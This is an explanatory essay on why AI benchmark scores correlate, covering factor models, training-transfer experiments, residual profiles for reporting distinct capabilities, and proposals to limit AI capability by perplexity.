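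Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined safety tests for AI agents and found that the choice of metric can decide whether a test appears to add anything to capability benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official metric also correlated strongly with MMLU, yet a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher on it than five of 21 real models.

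Low capability can also make a model look safer. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the comparison, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the worst accuracy on R-Judge's safe records. But AgentHarm also measures something besides weakness. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that its scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure something in common, not that either measures safety in general.

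A correlation found in a small sample of models can disappear in a larger one. Across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's safe records correlated at −0.64 with AgentHarm safety, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

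## Why scores rise together, and where the comparison with body size fails

At least four mechanisms would make every pair of benchmarks correlate positively. Models may differ in one underlying capability that affects every score. They may differ in many small abilities, with each benchmark using a different mixture of them. Abilities may start out separate and strengthen one another as a model learns. Developers may also work on everything at once, so that a well-funded model improves on every benchmark even if no skill helps any other. Any of the four can produce the earlier example of twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8, with identical eigenvalues in each case.

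### Thomson's overlapping abilities

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who described the positive manifold in 1904, attributed it to one general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued for decades that the correlations did not require one. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out his argument, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that models differ in N independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and that a benchmark score is the sum of the abilities the benchmark uses. Benchmark j uses a random fraction pⱼ of them, so its variance is pⱼN. Benchmarks j and k have about pⱼpₖN abilities in common, and that number is their covariance. The correlation is therefore

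r = pⱼpₖN / √(pⱼN × pₖN) = √(pⱼpₖ)

If every benchmark uses 80% of the abilities, the correlation between any two benchmarks is about 0.8. With 1,000 abilities, each benchmark uses 800 and any two share about 640, so their correlation is about 640/800 = 0.8. The overlap varies by chance, typically by about five abilities, so nearly all the correlations would lie between 0.78 and 0.82.

This example contains no general ability, but factor analysis would still produce a general factor. The correlation √(pⱼpₖ) is the product of √pⱼ and √pₖ, and in a one-factor model each correlation is also the product of two loadings. The "factor" here is the total of all 1,000 abilities, which correlates with each benchmark at √0.8, or 0.89. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) makes the same point with 2,766 independent abilities. It also reports a simulation of 1,000 random sets of positive correlations among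 five tests, in which a single factor explained 47% of the variance on average. A single factor often explains more than that in benchmark suites, so their correlations are unusually strong, but that does not show what causes them.

Tredoux objects that the correlations in Thomson's model come from assuming a pool of components that can help with any test, not from chance, and that such a pool is general ability under another name. The objection is fair for someone who only wants to predict scores, because the total of the abilities works as well as a single ability would. The difference matters more to a developer, who under Thomson's model would have 1,000 separate abilities to improve instead of one.

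More data of the same kind would not settle the dispute. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to test scores and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, despite their very different accounts of the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests checking whether scores free of error would lie on a line, as they would if one factor produced them all, or scatter around it, as they would if thousands of abilities did. An AI researcher could try this by averaging many runs of each benchmark. But Spearman also allowed each test its own specific ability, which would scatter the scores in the same way.

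### Mutual strengthening and improvement across the board

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, discuss a third model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues had proposed in 2006. In this model, called mutualism, growth in one ability helps others to grow. Better reading, for example, makes it easier to learn mathematics from a textbook. When growth stops, each ability has reached

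level = its own limit + m × (sum of the other abilities' levels)

where m is the strength of the help. If the limits are independent and there are twelve abilities, an m of only 1/13 makes all of them correlate at exactly 0.8. Small amounts of help add up because each ability receives it from eleven others, which have themselves received help.

The fourth explanation doesn't require any connection between abilities. If a developer's overall effort accounts for 80% of the variance in every benchmark, the correlations are again 0.8, but the common cause is the company's budget and staff rather than something in the model.

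The explanations differ in what should happen when a developer trains a model for one benchmark and leaves the others alone:

| Explanation | What makes every pair correlate at 0.8 | Gain on the other benchmarks, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | The cause explains 80% of the variance in each benchmark | Equal if training improves the common cause, none if it improves only a specific skill |
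| Overlapping abilities | Each benchmark uses a random 80% of the abilities | About 80%, if training improves all the target's abilities evenly |
| Mutual strengthening | Each of twelve abilities adds 1/13 of its level to every other | One third |
| Developers improve everything | Overall effort explains 80% of the variance in each benchmark | None |

The percentages depend on these simple assumptions. In Thomson's model, for instance, training that improved one ability would raise scores on about 80% of the other benchmarks by the same small amount and leave the rest unchanged. The table shows that identical correlations can occur with complete transfer between skills or with none.

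### The deep and the contingent world

Epoch AI describes two extremes, a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. In both worlds, new models beat old ones on nearly every benchmark, and the tables of scores look much the same.

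AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word in ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks.

Epoch AI treats Claude's mixed profile, good at computer work but less so at vision and mathematics, as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since nobody would need to buy practice tasks for each industry if skills transferred freely. This evidence is still indirect, because the specialised data might improve other skills too. The question matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, models can keep improving on every front only as long as developers can pay for each improvement separately.

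One proposed test is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But, as Epoch AI notes, outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Training a model on one skill and measuring the others avoids this problem, because the experimenter controls what the model is trained on.

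### What narrow training does to other skills

Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one type of automatically checked puzzle and tested them on types they had never practised. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8% and on a set of cognition tasks by 13.1%, although performance on the games themselves improved little. Training on logic improved performance on the cognition tasks by 13.3% and on graph problems by 9.1%.

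*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance, a loss that none of the simple models above predicts. Training on code raised scores on other skills if the model had already learned to follow instructions, but lowered them otherwise. Models without that earlier training picked up rigid habits from code, so the scoring program had trouble finding their answers to other questions.

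*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that mathematics benefits from training in other fields, and science does so to a lesser extent, but logic and puzzle skills respond mainly to their own practice material. After training on science, a model with 4 billion parameters changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 9.6% | 36.9% | 27.3 |
| Logic | 22.3% | 25.9% | 3.6 |
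| Puzzles | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.3 |

The gains on logic and puzzles are 13% and 8% of the gain on science, and such small ratios are close to the contingent world. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 9.6% is often failing to give an answer that the scoring program accepts. More than half of the 27-point gain could therefore come from learning to answer in the right form. The same doubt applies to gains on tasks a model never practised, and in *REASONING GYM* the reward included some credit for format.

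Transfer can also run mainly in one direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with another AI model grading the answers, improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an automatic answer checker did much less for open-ended tasks. Correlations cannot show the direction of transfer, because the correlation between two scores is the same in either order.

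Together, the experiments fit neither extreme. Some skills transfer widely and others hardly at all, as one would expect if benchmarks share some abilities but not others. The last two studies used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and larger models may generalise better. A more decisive experiment would start with two copies of a strong model that already follows the required answer formats. A developer would train one copy on a single skill and the other on a broad mixture, using the same amount of computation for each, then test both on skills that neither had practised. In a fully deep world, the narrow copy would do about as well as the broad one.

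### Whether models have an equivalent of body weight

A biologist who extracts a size factor from bone lengths can check it by weighing the animal. For language models, the closest equivalent to weight is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers can calculate it without any benchmark after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large amount of text. This is close to the deep view, with perplexity in the role of body weight.

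Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists examples. Loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and AECI is a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
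|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well but differ by more than 15 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four OpenAI models but ranks third in capability.

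Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' overall trend (95% interval 35% to 75%). At least two stages of training therefore contribute to the general factor. We cannot tell from these figures whether reinforcement learning on some tasks improved all the others or developers trained on more tasks.

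### Units, floors and ceilings

The comparison with body size is also weaker because benchmark scores don't share a unit. Lengths do, and taking their logarithms lets us compare proportional growth, so we can meaningfully say that a turtle's shell grows more slowly in width than in length. Ten points on a science exam and ten points on a coding test are amounts of different things. Standardising each benchmark's scores doesn't solve this, because it hides any difference in how fast they grow, as it hid the allometry in Klingenberg's example.

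A common scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index reduces the problem, but the ADeLe Team points out that such scales depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. The team's own system defines 18 abilities in advance and uses written criteria to rate the level of each ability that a question requires. These levels don't change when new models are added, but they are still ratings, so level 4 is not twice level 2 in the way that 40 mm is twice 20 mm.

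Test scores also have a floor and a ceiling, which can create a second dimension where none exists. Suppose that five models differ in one ability and nothing else. They take an easy and a hard benchmark, both with the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, and there is no random error:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
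| Hard benchmark | 0% | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

The two benchmarks rank the models identically, but their correlation is only 0.56 because the easy one separates the weak models and the hard one separates the strong ones. A principal component analysis would assign 22% of the variance to a second component that contrasts the easy benchmark with the hard one. Converting each exact score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) would raise the correlation to 1. This works less well for real scores near 0 or 1, since a model with a perfect score could be slightly or vastly better than the benchmark requires.

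Unlike body measurements, benchmark scores have a fixed maximum. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated that MMLU levels off at about 94% and GPQA Diamond at 92%. These estimates are rough, since the fitted limit for the programming test HumanEval was an impossible 104%. Once scores approach the limit, developers replace the benchmark with a harder one, so AI researchers cannot keep using the same tests the way a biologist can keep measuring the same bones in a population for ten years.

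### Models with common ancestors

AI models, like animals, descend from earlier ones, so the comparison works well on this point. Leaderboards contain many variants of a few base models. Krakauer notes that even among separately built models, nearly all learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

Relatedness reduces the amount of evidence in a table. If n models come in families of m, and models in the same family correlate at c, the table is worth about

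n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent models for estimating an average. A thousand variants of five base models, with m = 200 and c = 0.9, are worth between five and six. The variants can still show how tuning changes scores, but they say very little about how base models differ.

Biologists handle this by using the family tree. One method analyses the differences between pairs of closely related species, which cancels out whatever the two inherited from their common ancestor. An AI researcher could likewise subtract a base model's scores from those of its tuned versions and check whether the changes correlate across benchmarks. This would also be closer to a training experiment than comparing unrelated models.

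The method needs a known tree, and AI models often lack one. Developers merge several models into one or train a new model on another's answers, so a model can have many parents. Companies also rarely publish the full ancestry of their products.

### Tests that models fail, and training that follows the tests

Anatomists choose bones they can find and measure reliably, whereas benchmark designers often choose questions that current models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

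Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a similar filter to questions that are easy for people. They gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The filter is fairly loose, since a question that every model had a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try would still pass about 64% of the time.

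Choosing benchmark questions because leading models fail them is like measuring only the body parts that are small in the largest known animals. It can weaken a new benchmark's correlation with the general factor, and it puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against other models. Human intelligence tests have the opposite bias because psychologists construct them to correlate with one another, as *g, a Statistical Myth* notes. Epoch AI suspects that further selection happens after publication, because a benchmark attracts attention when the best models do badly on it.

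Developers respond to the benchmarks that attract attention. Krakauer describes a feedback loop in which AI companies optimise for known tests and designers build new ones with the models' abilities in mind. Body measurement has no such loop, because bones do not change shape to improve their measurements. If companies all work on the same ten popular benchmarks, scores on those ten will rise together, and the companies' shared priorities will look like general capability in a factor analysis. Comparing scores on each popular benchmark with scores on an unpublished one that tests the same skill would show how much of the rise is specific to the published questions.

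Selective breeding is a closer parallel to AI training than natural growth is. A breeder who selects hens for one trait can see which other traits also change, which reveals connections that measurements of an unselected flock cannot. AI developers run the equivalent experiment whenever they train for a benchmark, but they rarely publish how scores on all the other benchmarks changed.

### How the factors depend on who takes the test

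The ADeLe Team argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", meaning that they excel at some hard tasks and fail at easy ones. But the team also notes that factors cannot reveal an ability that all models share or all lack. If every model were excellent at algebra and very bad at counting objects in a picture, all of them would be equally jagged, yet neither skill would appear as a factor.

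Visual perception comes close to such a shared weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. On counting, accuracy ranged only from 4.6% to 27.5%, and 61.8% of the questions were not solved by any model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models to questions about images. Errors in perception caused 53% of them, missed inferences about things not directly visible caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

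*Humanity's First Exam* shows that the scoring rule also affects how much models' scores differ. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. An analysis of consistency scores could therefore find real differences between these models, whereas their single-try scores have almost no variance to analyze.

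Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which is a reason to treat vision as a separate factor. Correlations between finished models cannot show this kind of difference, because it appears only when researchers change one thing and compare how the scores respond. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this is weaker evidence because the share depends on how many visual questions the benchmark contains.

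Adding people to the table reveals weaknesses that the models share. Suppose four models score 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% on a science exam and 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on visual puzzles, a correlation of 0.99. Two groups of people are then added. Both score 25% on the exam, but they score 90% and 95% on the puzzles. The correlation across all six rows falls to −0.27 and the positive manifold disappears, although no model's score has changed. A table of lizard measurements would change in a similar way if somebody added snakes, which are long but have no legs.

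This problem arose with real data during the development of the four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its designers first tried to place nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on a single scale with the models, but this required leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. With four axes, they could put those benchmarks back. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people without training in the field scored 22%, slightly below guessing, while the best model scored 95%.

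People outscore models on the index's axis for older question-answering tests, but the eight benchmarks that best define this axis have no results from any model released after mid-2024. People are therefore ahead of older models, and current ones might well close the gap.

People do not outperform models on every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tests how well a viewer can work out where objects end up after something moves. On its questions about distance limits, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%, though the comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. A single "vision" axis might therefore be as misleading as a single general one.

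In Krakauer's data, the choice of models also affects the smaller factors. After removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.92 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. The correlation was 0.13 among models from the next six months. Each group had only seven models, so chance could explain the fall just as well as specialisation could.

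Krakauer also interprets the mostly negative correlations that remain across all 19 models as trade-offs beneath the general factor. The subtraction itself explains them at least as well, because removing an equally weighted component from five columns of unrelated noise produces an average correlation of −1/4, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The date adjustment, which does not have this side effect, left only positive correlations.

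### What carries over from bones

The redundancy calculation works as well for benchmarks as for bone measurements because it uses only the correlations, not their cause. Twelve scores that correlate at 0.8 overlap just as much whether one capability, a thousand small ones or a company's budget produced them. Small components can also separate groups in benchmark data, as they can in the painted turtle measurements.

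The biological meaning of the first component does not apply to benchmark scores. Sewall Wright had independent evidence from breeding experiments that some genes affect the growth of the whole body. Training experiments on language models have so far shown only that training on one task improves performance on some other tasks but not others.

Extrapolating from the general factor is reliable only when the new model resembles those used to find the factor. A palaeontologist can estimate the size of an extinct animal from one thigh bone if the animal had roughly the same proportions as its living relatives. A similar condition applied when a method predicted a language model's scores on 112 tasks from 16 questions, because it had learned its patterns from 55 other models, most of them trained in broadly similar ways. A model that scored well because it was trained intensively on a few tasks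 could match those models on the 16 questions and score far below the prediction on other tasks.

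## How to separate and report distinct capabilities

A single general score would mislead anyone assessing a model that owes its results to intensive training on a few tasks. A report is more informative if it also lists the benchmarks where the model does better or worse than its general score predicts. These differences are easy to get wrong, so evaluators should make most of their decisions about method before looking at them. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever method gives the most interesting profile.

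### Choosing the question and the models

Choosing the question to answer comes first because it determines which models belong in the score matrix. A buyer choosing between current products needs models released at about the same time, while a researcher tracking progress also needs old ones. The choice of models changes the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for some models' rankings to differ between benchmarks.

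The analyst should then set the rules for including models and benchmarks. Zhu kept a benchmark if at least 60 models had a score on it, and a model if it had scores on at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that passed. Zhu confirmed these limits by counting the available scores without looking at their values, so the limits could not favour a particular result. However, Zhu left MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the complete sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. That analysis therefore could not have found a separate factor for vision.

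The matrix should have one row per base model where possible, because related models add little independent evidence and, as Hardy and colleagues note, pull the factors towards the largest families. Even a few extra rows can change the result. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of common variance is 74.5% with 96 rows, but 90.2% with the 89 rows in the version that has one per base model. If removing variants would leave too few models, the analyst can keep the variants and resample whole families when calculating intervals, so that near-copies do not count as separate evidence.

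### Preparing the scores

Percentage scores need a transformation because a benchmark separates models well only near its own difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off for a designer with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, they measure a narrow range of capability precisely. If their difficulty varies widely, they cover a wider range but less precisely, because there are few questions at each level.

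Log-odds stretch out the ends of the scale. For c correct answers out of n questions, a version that also works for perfect scores is

ln((c + ½) / (n − c + ½))

On a 100-question test, going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises this value by 0.04, but going from 99 to 100 raises it by 1.1. A single lucky answer near the top can therefore look like a large advance, so scores in that range should stay out of a residual profile. Epoch AI similarly requires a model to have scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain for its indices of single domains, such as mathematics.

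Missing scores are rarely missing at random. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish the results that make their models look good, and reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A published table should give the number of missing scores and mark any that the analyst estimated. It should not give a residual for an estimated score, because if the estimate came from the model's general standing, the residual will be close to zero whatever the model can do.

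Adjusting for release date makes sense only if the question is how a model compares with its contemporaries. The variance removed from each benchmark is a clearer figure to report than the change in the first factor's share, which is a poor measure of what the adjustment removed. Among 58 models with known training computation, Zhu found that adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Yet the second adjustment removed at least as much variance as the first, because adding a predictor to a regression never reduces the variance it explains. The first factor's share is calculated from the variance that remains, so it can rise or fall as more is removed.

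### Counting factors and leaving out the benchmark in question

Zhu's protocol uses two tests. Parallel analysis gives a cautious count of the factors, and held-out prediction can reveal structure that parallel analysis misses. When parallel analysis keeps one factor but several factors predict held-out data better than one, as in Zhu's data, a single index captures most of the differences between models but loses some information about every benchmark. Zhu regards this as a reason to report the benchmarks separately.

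To calculate a benchmark's residual, the analyst should estimate the general factor from the other benchmarks only, because a benchmark always correlates with an average that includes it. Even five uncorrelated benchmarks would each have a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with their own average. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and individual benchmarks, and notes that strong correlations are expected because each benchmark is an input to the index.

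Including the benchmark in the average also hides part of what is distinctive about it. With five benchmarks, a score that is unusually high by 1 raises the average by 0.2, so the gap between the score and the average is only 0.8.

### Two models on five benchmarks

Suppose an analyst wants to compare two invented models, A and B, against a reference set of 60 unrelated base models. Every pair of the five benchmarks correlates at 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the log-odds on each benchmark average 0 across the reference models, with a standard deviation of 1. The standardised score is then ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct answers.

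When all the correlations equal r, the best prediction of one benchmark from k others is

predicted score = (average of the k others) × kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With four other benchmarks and r = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.94. It is below 1 because a very high average is usually due in part to luck and to strengths that do not carry over to another benchmark. Model A averages 1.36 on the four benchmarks other than visual puzzles, so its predicted score on the puzzles is 1.28. Its actual score is 0.20, so the residual is −1.08.

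The residual contains noise from all five tests. With n questions, the standard error of a standardised score is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), and for the residual

error² = (error of this benchmark)² + (0.94/4)² × (sum of the other four squared errors)

For model A's visual puzzles, this gives an error of 0.15. The analyst is checking ten residuals. With 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 errors on either side, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one excluded zero, even if neither model had any real strengths or weaknesses. Dividing the 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero by ten gives 99.5% intervals, which extend 2.81 errors on either side. The residuals below are calculated from unrounded values.

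| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Correct | Standardised score | Predicted | Residual (99.5% interval) | Exceeds noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Science | 200 | 80% | 1.39 | 1.00 | +0.38 (±0.58) | No |
| A | Mathematics | 50 | 86% | 1.82 | 0.90 | +0.91 (±1.16) | No |
| A | Coding | 500 | 76% | 1.15 | 1.06 | +0.09 (±0.43) | No |
| A | Computer use | 300 | 75% | 1.10 | 1.07 | +0.03 (±0.49) | No |
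| A | Visual puzzles | 400 | 55% | 0.20 | 1.28 | −1.08 (±0.42) | Yes |
| B | Science | 200 | 72% | 0.94 | 1.18 | −0.24 (±0.51) | No |
| B | Mathematics | 50 | 70% | 0.85 | 1.21 | −0.36 (±0.89) | No |
| B | Coding | 500 | 79% | 1.32 | 1.09 | +0.23 (±0.41) | No |
| B | Computer use | 300 | 86% | 1.82 | 0.98 | +0.84 (±0.53) | Yes |
| B | Visual puzzles | 400 | 74% | 1.05 | 1.16 | −0.11 (±0.41) | No |

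Only two of the ten residuals exceed the noise: A's weakness on visual puzzles and B's strength in computer use. A's residual in mathematics is larger than B's in computer use, but it is based on 50 questions instead of 300. It would have exceeded an ordinary 95% interval (±0.81), and the analyst might have reported that A specializes in mathematics.

These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the prediction formula, which was estimated from only 60 reference models. Including it widens the interval to about ±0.53 for A's visual puzzles and about ±0.60 for B's computer use, but both conclusions still hold.

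A's poor visual score also lowers the predictions for its other four benchmarks, which makes A look better on them than it should. Without the visual puzzles, A's residual in science falls from +0.38 to +0.14, so it is worth recalculating the profile without any benchmark that stands out. Biologists create a more severe form of this artefact when they drop the first component.

Even a real residual may not be unusual. The reference models' residuals have a standard deviation of 0.50. If they follow a bell curve, about 3% of models depart from their prediction by as much as A does on visual puzzles. About 9%, or five or six of the 60 reference models, depart by as much as B does in computer use.

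The table shows that A does badly on one set of visual puzzles, perhaps because of how the evaluator presented the images. Before calling this a weakness in vision, the analyst should find a similar residual on a second visual benchmark with a different format.

### Why residuals are less reliable than scores

Subtracting one score from another removes what the two have in common, which is mostly real, and keeps the errors of both. Suppose two tests have the same variance, an average reliability of R and a correlation of r. The variance of the difference between their standardised scores is 2(1 − r), and 2(1 − R) of this is error. The reliability of the difference is therefore

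(R − r) / (1 − r)

With a reliability of 0.95 for each test, it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between the tests | Variance of the difference | Part that is error | Reliability of the difference | Questions needed for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | The same number |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3 times as many |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 9 times as many |
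| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the tests correlate as strongly as measurement error allows, so they measure the same thing and any difference between their scores is noise. Residuals from a general factor behave in nearly the same way as differences between scores. With five benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.95, the residuals have a reliability of about 0.75 if the benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and 0.50 if they correlate at 0.9. Measuring anything other than the general factor therefore takes more questions when that factor is stronger.

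Reliability also predicts how much of a residual will remain when somebody repeats the tests with new questions. At a reliability of 0.5, models with a residual of 1.0 will average only 0.5 the second time. The largest residual in a table is usually partly due to luck, so a developer should repeat that benchmark before basing an announcement on it.

### What to publish

For the two invented models, a short table is enough:

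| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General score (95% interval) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.63) | 1.27 (0.85 to 1.70) |
| Benchmarks that stand out | Visual puzzles: 55%, predicted 78% | Computer use: 86%, predicted 73% |
| Science | 80% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 86% | 70% |
| Coding | 76% | 79% |
| Computer use | 75% | 86% |
| Visual puzzles | 55% | 74% |

The general score uses all five benchmarks because we are not comparing any one of them with the rest here. It equals 1.065 times the average standardised score. The interval is ±0.43, which allows for noise in the tests and the small number of benchmarks. The models' general scores differ by only 0.07, so we cannot tell from these data which is more capable overall. But a buyer who needs a model to operate a computer has a good reason to prefer B.

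The raw scores belong in the table because, unlike the figures above them, they don't depend on the reference set. If the analyst adds twenty newer models, the general scores and residuals of A and B will change, but A will still have solved 55% of the visual puzzles. Readers also need the list of reference models, the number of questions in each benchmark and the rule for calling a residual notable.

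Many benchmark papers report much less than this. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### How current indices and system cards report scores

Epoch AI's general index provides the top row of such a table, with an estimate of uncertainty. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

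The single-domain indices come close to a residual profile. But the general index also includes the mathematics benchmarks, so the gap between a model's mathematics and general values is probably too small. The cybersecurity index has less of this problem because, as Epoch AI explains, it includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A domain value can also be based on as few as two benchmarks, in which case a gap of a few points may be noise.

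Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview to track how capability grows over time, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The companion page *Epoch AI* adds that Anthropic's data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The two are easy to confuse because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 on both scales.

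The internal version has the advantage that other developers cannot train for benchmarks they have never seen, but outsiders cannot check it or calculate residuals from it. A conventional release table, such as the one for Gemini 3, gives the raw scores but leaves readers to work out how many of its nineteen rows repeat each other.

### When a redundant benchmark is still necessary

A benchmark that correlates at 0.95 with the general factor adds little to a ranking of models, but it may still be essential for a decision that depends on a model's absolute level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear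 weapons. A model's rank doesn't determine whether it has this capability, since all the models being compared may have it.

The general score is not precise enough to replace the test. Suppose scores on a hazardous-biology benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and correlate at 0.95 with the general score. Predictions from the general score will then typically miss by 15 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 4.7 points. If the framework requires extra safeguards at 50%, a model with a predicted score of 46% has about a one-in-five chance of actually scoring above 50%.

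Testing the model directly also leaves some doubt. A score of 46% on 200 questions has a 95% interval of 39% to 53%, so the model's true score could still be above 50%. A cautious developer would compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, or add questions until the interval is narrow enough.

Rankings can also stay the same while levels change. Zhu mentions a price index built from benchmark scores. A separate analysis recalculated it without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that their questions may have been in the training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The contamination therefore mattered for estimating the rate of change, although somebody choosing a model could have ignored it.

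Even a precise benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without the model's help. These simulations measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate, which correlations between models cannot show. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that commitments to act when a model reaches a threshold rely on accurate evaluations.

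### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed giving a single measure, perplexity, a much larger role. Pachocki argued on November 22 that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross a limit only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

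On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. The post calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

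Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

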